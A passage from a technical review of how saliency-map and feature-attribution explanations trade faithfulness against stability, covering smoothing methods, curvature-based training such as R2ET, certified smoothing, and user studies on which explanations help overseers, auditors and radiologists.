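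For most methods nobody can write down the substitute model, so the researchers estimate the gap indirectly. They use a map's average spatial frequency to measure how fine its detail is, then compare it with that of the raw gradient's map. SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency by about 27% for a plain convolutional network with ReLUs, 6% for ResNet-50 and less than 1% for a vision transformer. GradCAM lowered it by about 25%, 49% and 18% for the same three networks. The gap on this measure therefore depends heavily on the network as well as the method.

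This estimate can miss large errors because average frequency does not depend on where the influential pixels are or whether their influence is positive or negative. For example, a map with every sign reversed would have an estimated gap of zero. A small gap therefore does not show that the map is accurate, although a large one does show that a method has changed the level of detail.

### Faithfulness averaged over noisy inputs

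In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) proposed MeTFA, which smooths with an estimate of the median instead of the mean. It explains several noisy copies of an input, sorts the scores for each feature, and averages only those within a confidence interval for the median. With ten copies and the usual 95% interval, it averages seven scores and discards three. A few extreme scores therefore have little effect, and MeTFA was slightly more stable than SmoothGrad in the researchers' tests.

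Taking the median can discard an extreme score that is correct. In the spike model at x₂ = 0.51, most copies made with noise of width 0.1 land well away from the spike, where x₂ has no influence, so the median gradient for x₂ is practically zero. The median tends to hide a dependency that is active in less than half of the neighbourhood, however large its effect.

Gan and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. For the ordinary measure, they deleted the pixels that a map marks as important, or inserted them into a blank image, and recorded how the model's score changed. For the robust measure, they repeated this on noisy copies of the image, using the same map, and averaged the results. They tested three explanation methods on 1,000 photographs. Higher faithfulness scores are better, and the arrows show the effect of MeTFA.

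| Method | Ordinary faithfulness | Robust faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.47 → 0.43 | 0.54 → 0.86 |
| RISE | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.38 → 0.85 |
| IGOS | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.25 → 0.28 |

For ScoreCAM and RISE, smoothing made the maps slightly less faithful to the model's behaviour on the exact image and much more faithful to its behaviour on noisy versions of it. Gan and colleagues suggest that the original maps score well on the exact image because they include features that noise easily disrupts. The model still depends on those features.

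The size of the robust gains calls for some caution, because the noise was probably strong enough to disrupt the model's own predictions. For ScoreCAM and RISE, part of the robust score after smoothing was about 1.29, where 1 is the model's score for the whole noisy image. This means that images with many pixels missing scored higher, on average, than complete ones.

In a further experiment, Gan and colleagues explained a model that labels the parts of a street scene, to find the areas outside an object that the model used to recognize it. With noise in the images, MeTFA removed 98% of these areas for trees and 92% for cars, but kept about 40% for riders, where the area often included the bicycle. The remaining areas preserved more than 99% of the measured faithfulness. Most of what smoothing removed therefore had little influence on the output, and the explanations still showed the model's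 dependence on the bicycle.

### Stability relative to the model's behaviour

Most of these studies count any change in an explanation as instability. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, instead divide the change in the explanation by a change in the model. Their relative output stability is

max ‖(φ(x) − φ(y)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(y)‖

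where y runs over neighbours of x that receive the same label and h is the score from which the model computes its output. The numerator is the proportional change in each feature's attribution. A small constant replaces the denominator when the two scores are almost equal. Two related measures divide by the proportional change in the input or in the network's internal representation. For all three, a higher value means less stability.

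The internal version addresses a problem that cannot be seen in the output. In one of the researchers' examples, a network gave neighbouring inputs the same label, although it represented some of them internally much like inputs from the other class. An explanation that changed between neighbours represented this differently might be correct.

On three datasets about credit, bail and income, SmoothGrad was the most stable of seven explanation methods, by 12.7% on average, on the measures that use the model's output and internal representation. This suggests that its stability on these datasets is not due only to how similar the inputs look. But the measures do not test whether the explanations are accurate.

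Like Kiourti and colleagues' measure, relative output stability penalizes an accurate gradient when two inputs have similar outputs for different reasons. For the inputs 0 and 0.0031 on the rippled line, the ratio is about 500, although both gradients are exact.

### Matching the width to the change

Studies seem to disagree about smoothing largely because they compare the attribution with different things. Ye and Farnia, like Mehrpanah and colleagues, use the raw gradient as the standard of faithfulness, so smoothing can only make an attribution less faithful. Yeh and colleagues compare the attribution's predictions with the model's actual responses to changes as large as blanking out a whole digit. The raw gradient predicts those responses badly, so smoothing can help. Gan and colleagues found that smoothing slightly reduced faithfulness for two of three methods on the exact image but improved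 it for all three on noisy copies.

For Gaussian changes, the best width can be worked out exactly from the formula that Yeh and colleagues derived for the attribution with the lowest infidelity. If the change I is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the formula reduces to

φ = E[∇f(x − I)]

which is SmoothGrad with a width of s. An overseer who wants to know how sensor noise affects an output should therefore smooth by the amount of that noise. Less smoothing includes detail that averages out over changes of that size, and more removes detail that affects them.

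Even the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity may describe the model poorly. In the oscillating model at x₂ = 0, suppose the changes to x₂ have a standard deviation of 0.05. The raw gradient has an infidelity of 0.062, and SmoothGrad with the matching width reduces this to 0.0049, the lowest that any attribution can achieve. But an attribution of zero, which implies that x₂ has no influence, has an infidelity of 0.0050. The smoothed attribution is barely better than this because no single number can describe an influence that keeps reversing. An overseer can detect this problem by comparing the attribution's infidelity with that of an attribution of zero. If the two are nearly equal, a plot of the output against x₂ would be more informative than any smoothed number.

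## Whether training a smoother model removes the conflict

Smoothing an explanation doesn't remove ripples from the model's output. A developer who still controls the training can make the model itself smoother instead. If the model's output varies smoothly enough, its exact gradient also changes gradually, so an explanation can be both faithful and stable.

Training a smoother model brings the gradients at neighbouring inputs closer together, so forcing an explanation to be stable causes less error. However, it can reduce accuracy, and it produces a different model from the one someone may have wanted explained.

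### Curvature and how fast gradients turn

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. For a model with one feature, it is the second derivative. For a model with many, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue in absolute value gives the fastest that the gradient can turn in any direction. If this value is at most K everywhere between x and y, then

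‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖y − x‖

*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, by Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, credits a bound of this kind to a 2020 paper by Zifan Wang and colleagues. The Kamath paper states the bound using only the curvature at x, so it is only an approximation. For example, the curve y = x³ has no curvature at zero, but its gradient rises from 0 there to 0.03 at x = 0.1.

Low curvature also makes the gradient more faithful for larger changes to the input. If the curvature is at most K and the input changes by I, the gradient's prediction of the change in output is off by at most K‖I‖²/2. When K is 0.2, the gradients at two inputs 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.02, and the prediction for a step of 0.1 is off by at most 0.001. The rippled line f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a K of 10,000, so its gradient can change by up to 10 over a distance of 0.001.

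Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) used this geometry to explain why attackers can manipulate explanations. As Sarpong and Commey summarize their account, a small movement across the creases of a ReLU network changes the attribution abruptly but hardly changes the prediction. One remedy is to replace the ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it:

softplus(z) = (1/ρ) · ln(1 + e^(ρz))

A larger ρ makes the bend sharper, and the curvature is never more than ρ/4.

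Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the bound for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where w is the list of weights and H is the activation function:

‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖y − x‖

Here φ is the gradient and H″ is the curvature of H. Suppose the weights have a length of 2 and the two inputs are 0.1 apart. The gradient can then change by up to 1 using softplus with ρ = 10, but only by up to 0.1 with ρ = 1. Smaller weights also reduce how much the gradient can change, which is why some researchers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to stabilize explanations. The formula also fits Mehrpanah and colleagues' finding that sharper activation functions give grainier maps.

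### Penalties and attacks during training

A self-explaining network produces its explanation as part of its prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed this design in a second 2018 paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. In the simplest version, the output is

f(x) = θ₁(x)·x₁ + … + θ_d(x)·x_d

where a neural network computes the weights θ(x) separately for each input. The weights serve as the explanation, and multiplying them by the features always reproduces the output exactly. The full design can use learned concepts in place of the raw features.

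However, weights that reproduce the output can still be unfaithful. If θ(x) = x, the model is f(x) = x². At x = 1 the weight is 1, which accounts for the whole output of 1. But raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.21, not the 0.1 that the weight predicts, because the weight also changes with x.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a training penalty, which in this simple version is the size of the difference between the gradient ∇f(x) and the weight θ(x). For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2 and the weight is 1, so the penalty is 1. For f(x) = 2x with a constant weight of 2, the penalty is 0. The penalty pushes the network towards weights that change slowly, and those weights correctly predict how the output responds to small changes in the input. Stability and faithfulness improve together here, but a heavy penalty leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

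Adversarial training has a different aim, which is to make the model's predictions robust. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered example. In symbols, training minimizes

E[max L(x + δ, y), over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

where L is the error, y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change δ. Nothing in this formula refers to the gradient's curvature. A ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01 has almost no effect on the error, so adversarial training has little reason to remove it.

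A curvature penalty directly discourages rapid changes in the gradient by adding the size of the Hessian to the quantity that training minimizes. Calculating the full Hessian takes too much computation for large models, so developers usually estimate its size by comparing the gradients at two nearby inputs.

### R2ET and the gaps between features

Low curvature does not always protect a list of the most important features, because even a slow turn of the gradient can swap two features with nearly equal influences. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, therefore proposed R2ET, which lowers the curvature and also widens the gaps between the features at the top of the list and the rest. It minimizes

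prediction error − λ₁ · (sum of gaps) + λ₂ · (size of Hessian)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each term. The sum covers every pair of one top feature and one lower feature, and each gap is the difference between their gradients.

Chen and colleagues proved that two features cannot swap places in the ranking unless the input changes by at least the gap between their scores divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can change. If the gap is 0.2 and the maximum rate is 4, no change smaller than 0.05 can swap them. Doubling the gap or halving the maximum rate would double this threshold.

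The "free" in the title probably means that R2ET adds little computation. It needs two extra backward passes through the network for each training step, while common forms of adversarial training search for each altered example over about 40 iterations. R2ET also uses no outside knowledge of the correct ranking. Each step is meant to preserve the ranking from the step before, so if the model already relies on a scanner mark, R2ET could strengthen that reliance.

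To test stability, Chen and colleagues searched for small changes to the input that remove features from the top of the list without changing the prediction. They also compared how faithful the gradient was for each model. The table gives results for an ordinary model, an adversarially trained model and R2ET, in that order. Adult, Bank and COMPAS are tabular datasets, and ADHD and BP are datasets of brain networks.

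| Data | Top features kept under attack (%) | Fall when top features are removed | Fall when only top features remain | Share removed before the decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 / 68.4 / 92.1 | 0.43 / 0.14 / 0.46 | 0.18 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.16 / 0.32 |
| Bank | 83.0 / 80.0 / 80.4 | 0.14 / 0.10 / 0.24 | 0.04 / 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.23 / 0.19 / 0.11 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 / 84.2 / 92.0 | 0.37 / 0.10 / 0.39 | 0.14 / 0.07 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.24 / 0.27 |
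| MNIST | 59.0 / 56.0 / 85.7 | 0.16 / 0.12 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.37 / 0.40 / 0.18 |
| ADHD | 45.5 / 59.4 / 71.6 | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.51 / 0.35 / 0.48 |
| BP | 69.4 / 72.0 / 71.5 | 0.06 / 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.42 |

Higher numbers are better in the first two columns of results and lower numbers in the last two. R2ET kept more of the top features than the ordinary model on every dataset except Bank, with the largest gains on MNIST and ADHD. Its faithfulness results were mixed. Removing its top features lowered the output most on all six datasets, but on the other two measures it was often no better than the ordinary model. It did worse on the three tabular datasets when only the top features remained.

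These faithfulness scores are hard to compare because they come from different models. On the tabular datasets, the adversarially trained model's output fell little when its top features were removed or when only those features remained, probably because the output responds weakly to most changes. If so, the scores reflect a difference between the models and are little evidence of which explanation is more accurate.

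Adversarial training may also look weaker here than it is, because Chen and colleagues used a fast version to keep training times similar. With one exception, they also reported only models whose predictions were nearly as good as the ordinary model's, so the table does not show how often training for stability made predictions much worse.

Other results suggest that the best method depends on the data. Replacing ReLU with softplus kept 99.5% of the top features on COMPAS but only 62.9% on MNIST. A curvature penalty alone kept 85.2% on MNIST, almost as many as R2ET. On Bank, a version of R2ET that widened the gaps and ignored curvature kept all the top features. Chen and colleagues recommend this version for data with few features.

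On COMPAS, the number of steps an attack on R2ET models needed to make two features swap places had a correlation of 0.89 with the average gap near the input and only 0.06 with the size of the Hessian. Curvature does determine how fast a gradient can turn, but an overseer who reads only the top of a list also needs to know how far the gradient must turn before the list changes.

### Where robustness and stability come apart

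Tan and Tian proved that robust models have stable explanations, but only under their own definitions. The connection is weaker in experiments. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained models had more stable attributions than ordinary models on smaller datasets, but not on larger ones. Success on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training would stabilize the explanations of a classifier for full-size medical scans.

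They also found that counting how many of the most influential pixels survive an attack, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, makes explanations look more fragile than they are, because a map that shifts by one pixel can get a very low score. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, maps from integrated gradients kept only about 40% of their top pixels under attack. When the researchers counted a pixel as kept if it moved by no more than one position, the share rose above 90%. R2ET's score on MNIST uses the strict measure, so part of its gain may come from preventing shifts that a viewer would hardly notice.

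Another 2024 paper, *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, used a training method that changed how stable an image classifier's explanations were without affecting how robust its classifications were. A developer who wants both properties should therefore measure both.

### Blurring inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues trained three versions of each image classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. A feature map is a grid showing how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each place in the image. The block blurs each map with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps, and adds the result to the originals. It is meant to damp sharp internal changes that make the gradient change direction quickly.

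They measured stability in two ways. For input-side stability, they added noise to an image without changing the predicted label and compared the two saliency maps. Adversarial training made the maps more similar, and blurring made them more similar still. For output-side stability, they used Agarwal and colleagues' relative output stability, where higher values mean less stability. The table lists the ordinary, adversarially trained and blurred models in that order. ImageNette is a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

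| Images | Accuracy (%) | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made output-side stability worse in every comparison. Blurring recovered some of the loss, but the ordinary model still had the best value each time. Results with other filters varied. A mean filter gave better stability than the ordinary model on ImageNette for both kinds of explanation, but on Fashion-MNIST it made integrated gradients less stable than adversarial training alone did.

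Input-side and output-side stability can move in opposite directions because the output-side measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's scores. Suppose a slight change to an image changes an ordinary model's explanation by 20% and its score by 0.1, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 15% and 0.05, the ratio rises to 3, even though the explanation changes less. The measure also uses proportional changes in the explanation, so a pixel whose attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change. Adversarial training tends to produce sparser maps with more of these tiny values, so the worse ratios may come partly from the measure. The input-side result matters more to a radiologist who wants a map that changes little with scanner noise.

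Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 10 percentage points on two datasets and by more than 25 on ImageNette, where blurring lowered it by another 4. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 4.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10 but only from 1.6% to 12.2% on ImageNette. Faithfulness, measured by removing the most influential pixels, mostly stayed level or improved. One exception was integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, where blurring lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.28.

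Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from the three versions, without saying which was which. The students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and the averages were 2.08 for the ordinary models, 2.99 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for the blurred ones. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When the students saw all three maps together, 58% chose the blurred model's map as the easiest to understand.

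So the students least trusted the models that were most accurate on ordinary images. Some praised the blurred models' maps for matching the object better, but a map can match the object even if the model didn't rely on the object. The ratings show that people prefer cleaner maps, but not whether those maps help anyone notice a wrong prediction.

### A guarantee about added features

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, also change the model, but they guarantee a different property, which they call stability. Their explanations are lists of features that are enough to produce the prediction, and an explanation is stable if revealing more features never changes that prediction. In one example, SHAP selected a quarter of a goldfish photograph, and the classifier still recognized the fish from those parts alone. When the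 researchers revealed one more patch, the classifier's answer changed to "axolotl", a kind of salamander.

Checking every combination of extra features is impractical, so one approach is to build a model for which a limited guarantee is easy to prove. The new model makes many copies of the input, and in each copy it keeps each feature with probability p and blanks out the rest. It averages the original classifier's outputs over the copies.

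Revealing one more feature can affect only the copies that keep it, which are a share p of the total, so it moves the probability of any category by at most p. The leading category's margin over the next one then shrinks by at most 2p. The prediction is therefore safe for up to r added features, where

r = margin / 2p

If p is 1/8 and the margin is 0.8, then r is 3.2, and adding any three features does not change the prediction. Since the margin cannot exceed 1, the guarantee covers at most four added features at this value of p. A smaller p extends the guarantee, but the classifier must then use very incomplete images.

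This property is separate from stability between similar inputs. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish, and either one is enough for the prediction. A slight change to the photograph could switch the explanation from one fish to the other. Both explanations could still pass Xue and colleagues' test, since revealing more of the image might not change the prediction in either case. Conversely, a method that always selected the top left corner would be perfectly stable between inputs, but revealing the rest of the photograph could easily change the prediction.

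The guarantee also applies only to the averaged model. If a hospital uses the original classifier, an explanation of the averaged model may fail as soon as another patch appears.

### A different model

The same objection applies to every method that changes the model. Retraining produces a new model with stable explanations, but someone may need an explanation of the old model. For example, the lender's rippled model rejected the applicant with x = 0.507 because the ripple lowered her score to just below the cut-off of 0.5. A retrained model without the ripple would score her at 0.507 and approve her. Its explanation would be faithful and stable, but it could not explain why the old model rejected her.

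Retraining can change what a model relies on even when its overall performance hardly changes. Dhayalkar (2026) notes in *Reasoning Stabilization Point* that fine-tuning a language model can improve its results on a task while subtly altering the evidence it uses. Chen and colleagues tried to limit such changes by starting from the ordinary model, training for at most ten more rounds and stopping if its ranking of features or its performance moved too far from the original. The version of R2ET that only widens gaps then kept 97.8% to 100% of the top features under attack on the three tabular datasets. But on the Bank dataset, two methods that penalize curvature could not preserve both the original ranking and performance. Even a retrained model that preserves both may decide some cases differently from the original.

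The objection has little force for a developer who has not yet deployed anything. The new model is the one people will use, so its explanations describe the right system. If the CT tool misreads a few bright specks as blood, a smoothed explanation may hide the mistake, whereas retraining the tool to be less sensitive to the specks can remove it. But a real bleed may also cover only a few pixels, and a model that is less sensitive to every small change may miss it. The developer has to weigh this risk against the clearer explanations, and the falls in accuracy that Bhusal and colleagues measured would be hard to justify in a hospital.

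An auditor who receives a finished system cannot retrain it, and should be more cautious if the developer trained it to have good explanations. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, train a model so that its explanations score better on two common measures of faithfulness. This may make the model easier to explain, but a high score on those measures is then weaker evidence of faithfulness than it would be for a model not trained on them. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can train a model to discriminate on real cases while LIME and SHAP give innocent-looking explanations. The model behaves differently on the artificial inputs these methods use, so an auditor should also test it with realistic ones.

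The curvature account is still useful to an auditor because it applies to any model with a gradient. The auditor can estimate how fast the gradient turns near a given input by comparing gradients at several nearby inputs. If it turns slowly, the exact gradient is already stable and needs no smoothing. If it turns quickly, no explanation of that model can be both stable and accurate about very small changes to the input, so the auditor has to decide which matters more for the case at hand.

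## Whether the overseer's task should decide

The third view is that the choice between a faithful explanation and a stable one should depend on the overseer's task. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave separate answers for debugging and understanding. Other researchers have since developed a theory for this view and a way to produce explanations that meet specified requirements, and have tested parts of the view on people.

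### What the word "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues make the best theoretical case, although they discuss only faithfulness, not stability. They argue that the requirement to be faithful is incomplete. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of important features does not. It could mean that the output depends on those features, or that those features are enough to produce it.

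Suppose a CT scan shows two pools of blood and a scanner mark. The tool adds 0.6 to the probability of bleeding if it detects at least one pool, and another 0.3 for the mark, which gives 0.9. One explanation names the left pool and another names the mark. Two common measures of faithfulness rank them in opposite orders:

- **Sufficiency** keeps only the named feature. The left pool alone gives 0.6 and the mark alone gives 0.3, so this measure prefers the pool.
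- **Comprehensiveness** removes the named feature. Removing the left pool changes nothing, because the right one remains, while removing the mark lowers the probability to 0.6. This measure prefers the mark.

Both measures are calculated correctly, but they test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues write such measures in a common form:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(ω)], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

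Here ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and A combines the scores. For infidelity, ν is the distribution of the change I, ℓ is the negative squared error, and A is the average. They rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They conclude that the measures all use the model's behaviour as their standard but differ in choices that the general requirement leaves open. More precise measurement cannot settle those choices, so the reasons for them have to come from how people will use the explanation.

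This accounts for much of the conflict between faithfulness and stability. On the rippled line, for example, whether the exact gradient or the stable attribution scores better depends on the choice of ν. However, the formula scores the explanation of one input at a time, so an overseer who wants to compare explanations across cases has a reason to value stability that none of the three choices includes.

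### Credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues test their theory on a US legal requirement that lenders send applicants they turn down a notice stating the "principal reasons". The requirement, which dates from 1976, is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants correct errors or qualify later. Official guidance requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but it does not prescribe a method for choosing them.

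Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. A factor's share is its average effect on the score over every order in which the factors could switch from the reference's values to the applicant's. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

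Shanklin and colleagues think the setting justifies one choice, using a reference close to the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a stronger applicant.

They find no such answer for factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving each of the first two factors 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named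 factor. If that figure was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can fail, for example when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing just one then has no effect, so the notice might name neither. Even a task with a detailed legal purpose can therefore narrow the choice of measure without settling it.

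### Explanations made to order

*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* turns the choice into numbers. The user gives each property a weight, and the method finds the attributions that minimize the weighted total. For faithfulness and stability, the total is

λ₁ · Σ ‖φ(xₙ) − ∇f(xₙ)‖² + λ₂ · Σ s(xₙ, xₘ) · ‖φ(xₙ) − φ(xₘ)‖²

The first sum penalizes distance from the exact gradient. The second penalizes differences between the attributions of each pair of inputs, weighted by s. The method can also penalize long explanations.

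The two inputs on the rippled line have gradients of 11 and −9. If we count the pair once with s = 1, putting all the weight on faithfulness gives attributions of 11 and −9. Weighting faithfulness and stability equally gives 4.3 and −2.3, and weighting them 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1.5 and 0.5.

On most of the simple functions in the paper's tests, only this method covered the full range of best possible trade-offs between faithfulness and stability. But the tests treated every pair of inputs as equally similar, however far apart, so they measured how uniform the explanations were across all inputs rather than how stable they were between nearby ones. They also measured faithfulness as closeness to the raw gradient, which already assumes the overseer cares about very small changes in the input.

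The method does not determine which weights to choose. The paper recommends faithfulness for audits and stability for what-if questions, and both recommendations come from a single experiment with people.

### An experiment with imaginary patients

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment, in which people made medical decisions about aliens so that prior knowledge could not help them. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each saw one kind of attribution: as faithful as possible, stable, sparse (with few features), or both stable and sparse. After ten practice cases, they answered 30 questions on one task.

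In one task, participants judged whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. The trait's influence was often small, and faithful explanations clearly beat the other three kinds. In another, participants predicted whether a risk score would fall after one measurement changed. The model behind the score followed a trend with wiggles. Stable explanations beat all the others among the top-scoring half of participants, but among all participants they clearly beat only the sparse ones. When participants had to predict the model's output, faithful explanations beat stable ones, though the difference was clear only in the top half.

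This is the most direct evidence for letting the task decide, but it is weak. Each group had only about ten people. Nofshin and colleagues deliberately chose models that force a trade-off, and they favoured test questions on which simulated users had already shown the expected difference. Selecting the top half by score also makes differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Some participants with stable explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the trend from the practice cases. The what-if result may also be weak evidence about stability, because if the changes in the questions were large compared with the wiggles, the stable explanation was also the more faithful one for those changes.

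### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues created four kinds of fault in image classifiers and checked whether 15 attribution methods revealed them.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant cue | Put all birds against sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | They highlighted the background |
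| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures | Maps for mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a correctly trained model |
| Damaged weights | Replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer | Guided Backprop and similar methods barely responded to changes in the higher layers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Used pictures of a kind absent from the model's training | Maps often looked like those from a suitable model, although the pixel rankings differed widely |

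Only the irrelevant cue showed up clearly across the methods. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the gradient's similarity to an ideal map of the background was 0.62 and SmoothGrad's was 0.63. Smoothing made almost no difference, as expected for a cue that fills most of the picture and survives small changes. The researchers did not set out to plant a fragile fault, so the tests do not show whether developers need the dependencies that smoothing removes.

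The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions, and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both models.

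Most participants noticed that the background model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because those models' predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions when they know less about the subject than they do about dogs.

### Naming the feature a model used

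Yeh and colleagues tested whether people could tell if a classifier relied on a picture or its caption. Each of the 16 participants judged two classifiers with each of four explanations, giving 32 answers per explanation.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Lowest-infidelity attribution | 0.00 | 88% |

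Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Smoothing cut infidelity by almost a third but added just one correct answer out of 32. Only the attribution with the lowest infidelity clearly helped, so matching the explanation to the question mattered far more here than smoothing.

### Showing or hiding uncertainty

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, studied explanations based on unreliable measurements. Participants accepted or rejected wines with the help of a system that predicted a quality score from five chemical readings, two of which were uncertain. Some explanations showed how much that uncertainty affected each attribution. Others suppressed it by reducing the attributions of the uncertain readings and shifting influence to the rest. In one example, suppression cut the attribution of alcohol from 2.5 to 1.3.

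The analysis covered 131 people, each of whom judged 15 wines with each of two versions of the system. With ordinary attributions, they made an average of 12.6 correct decisions out of 15. Suppression raised the average by 1.29 and increased trust. Showing the uncertainty made each decision take about 20% longer and did not improve accuracy.

However, the system's prediction was on the right side of the cut-off for every wine, so anyone who trusted it more would get more answers right. The experiment therefore could not show whether suppression also makes people accept wrong predictions. It is also only indirect evidence about stability, because a model may depend on alcohol in the same way for every wine even when the alcohol reading is uncertain.

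### Four oversight tasks

The experiments suggest that the best explanation varies with the question. But most oversight tasks involve several questions, so naming the task is often not enough to determine which explanation is best.

When repairing a model, a developer who suspects that the scanner mark caused a bad output should use an attribution with low infidelity, measured by removing the mark. A developer who has a bad output but no suspected cause needs a fuller list of the model's dependencies, including fragile ones. After the repair, that developer also needs to know what the model does consistently, to check that the fix works on other scans. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) suggests that developers need explanations that reproduce all of a classifier's scores, while end users need only ones that reproduce the predicted category, but it did not test this on people.

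If the law forbids the use of some feature, even a small or rare influence matters, so whoever approves deployment should ask for the largest effect found rather than the average. To judge whether the model is generally suitable, the approver needs to know which dependencies hold across the inputs it will receive. Direct tests may be more persuasive than either kind of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' background model correctly told sky from bamboo in 97% of pictures with no animal in them, which is clearer evidence that it relied on the background than a saliency map.

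A radiologist checking an AI's individual decisions has little time and sees scans that vary with ordinary scanner noise, so an explanation smoothed by that amount of noise is a reasonable default. It should come with a warning whenever a slight change to the scan would reverse the AI's reading, because a fragile dependency can then determine what happens to the patient.

**Contesting a decision.** In the earlier example, the rippled model rejects an applicant with x = 0.507, giving her a score of 0.498. Her x is slightly too high compared with an approved applicant at 0.505 and too low compared with one at 0.7, and both statements are true of the model. If she wants to qualify next time, she is safer following the stable explanation and raising x, because every value above 0.51 passes, while lowering x to 0.501 would lead to another rejection. But her best evidence that the decision was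 arbitrary is the fragile dependency, which shows that the lender approved someone with a lower x.

In all four tasks, the useful instruction specifies which change to the input matters, which outcome it might affect and how large an error is acceptable, rather than just naming a goal such as "debugging" or "understanding".

### When nobody knows there is a fault

Choosing an explanation by task depends on overseers knowing which task they are doing, and often they don't. A radiologist who reads an explanation to understand a scan has no reason to start debugging the tool unless something looks wrong. If her default explanation leaves out the bright specks that misled the tool, she won't see the clue that would have made her ask for a fuller explanation.

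This is a serious objection to separating the two purposes in advance, but software can check for problems before anyone suspects one. It can make small changes to each input and test whether the stable explanation predicts how the model's output changes. In the narrow-spike model from the discussion of smoothing, the smoothed attribution has an infidelity of about 1.7 at x₂ = 0.51 for steps of 0.01 in either direction, compared with 0.29 for the raw gradient. A gap that large could automatically trigger a fuller explanation.

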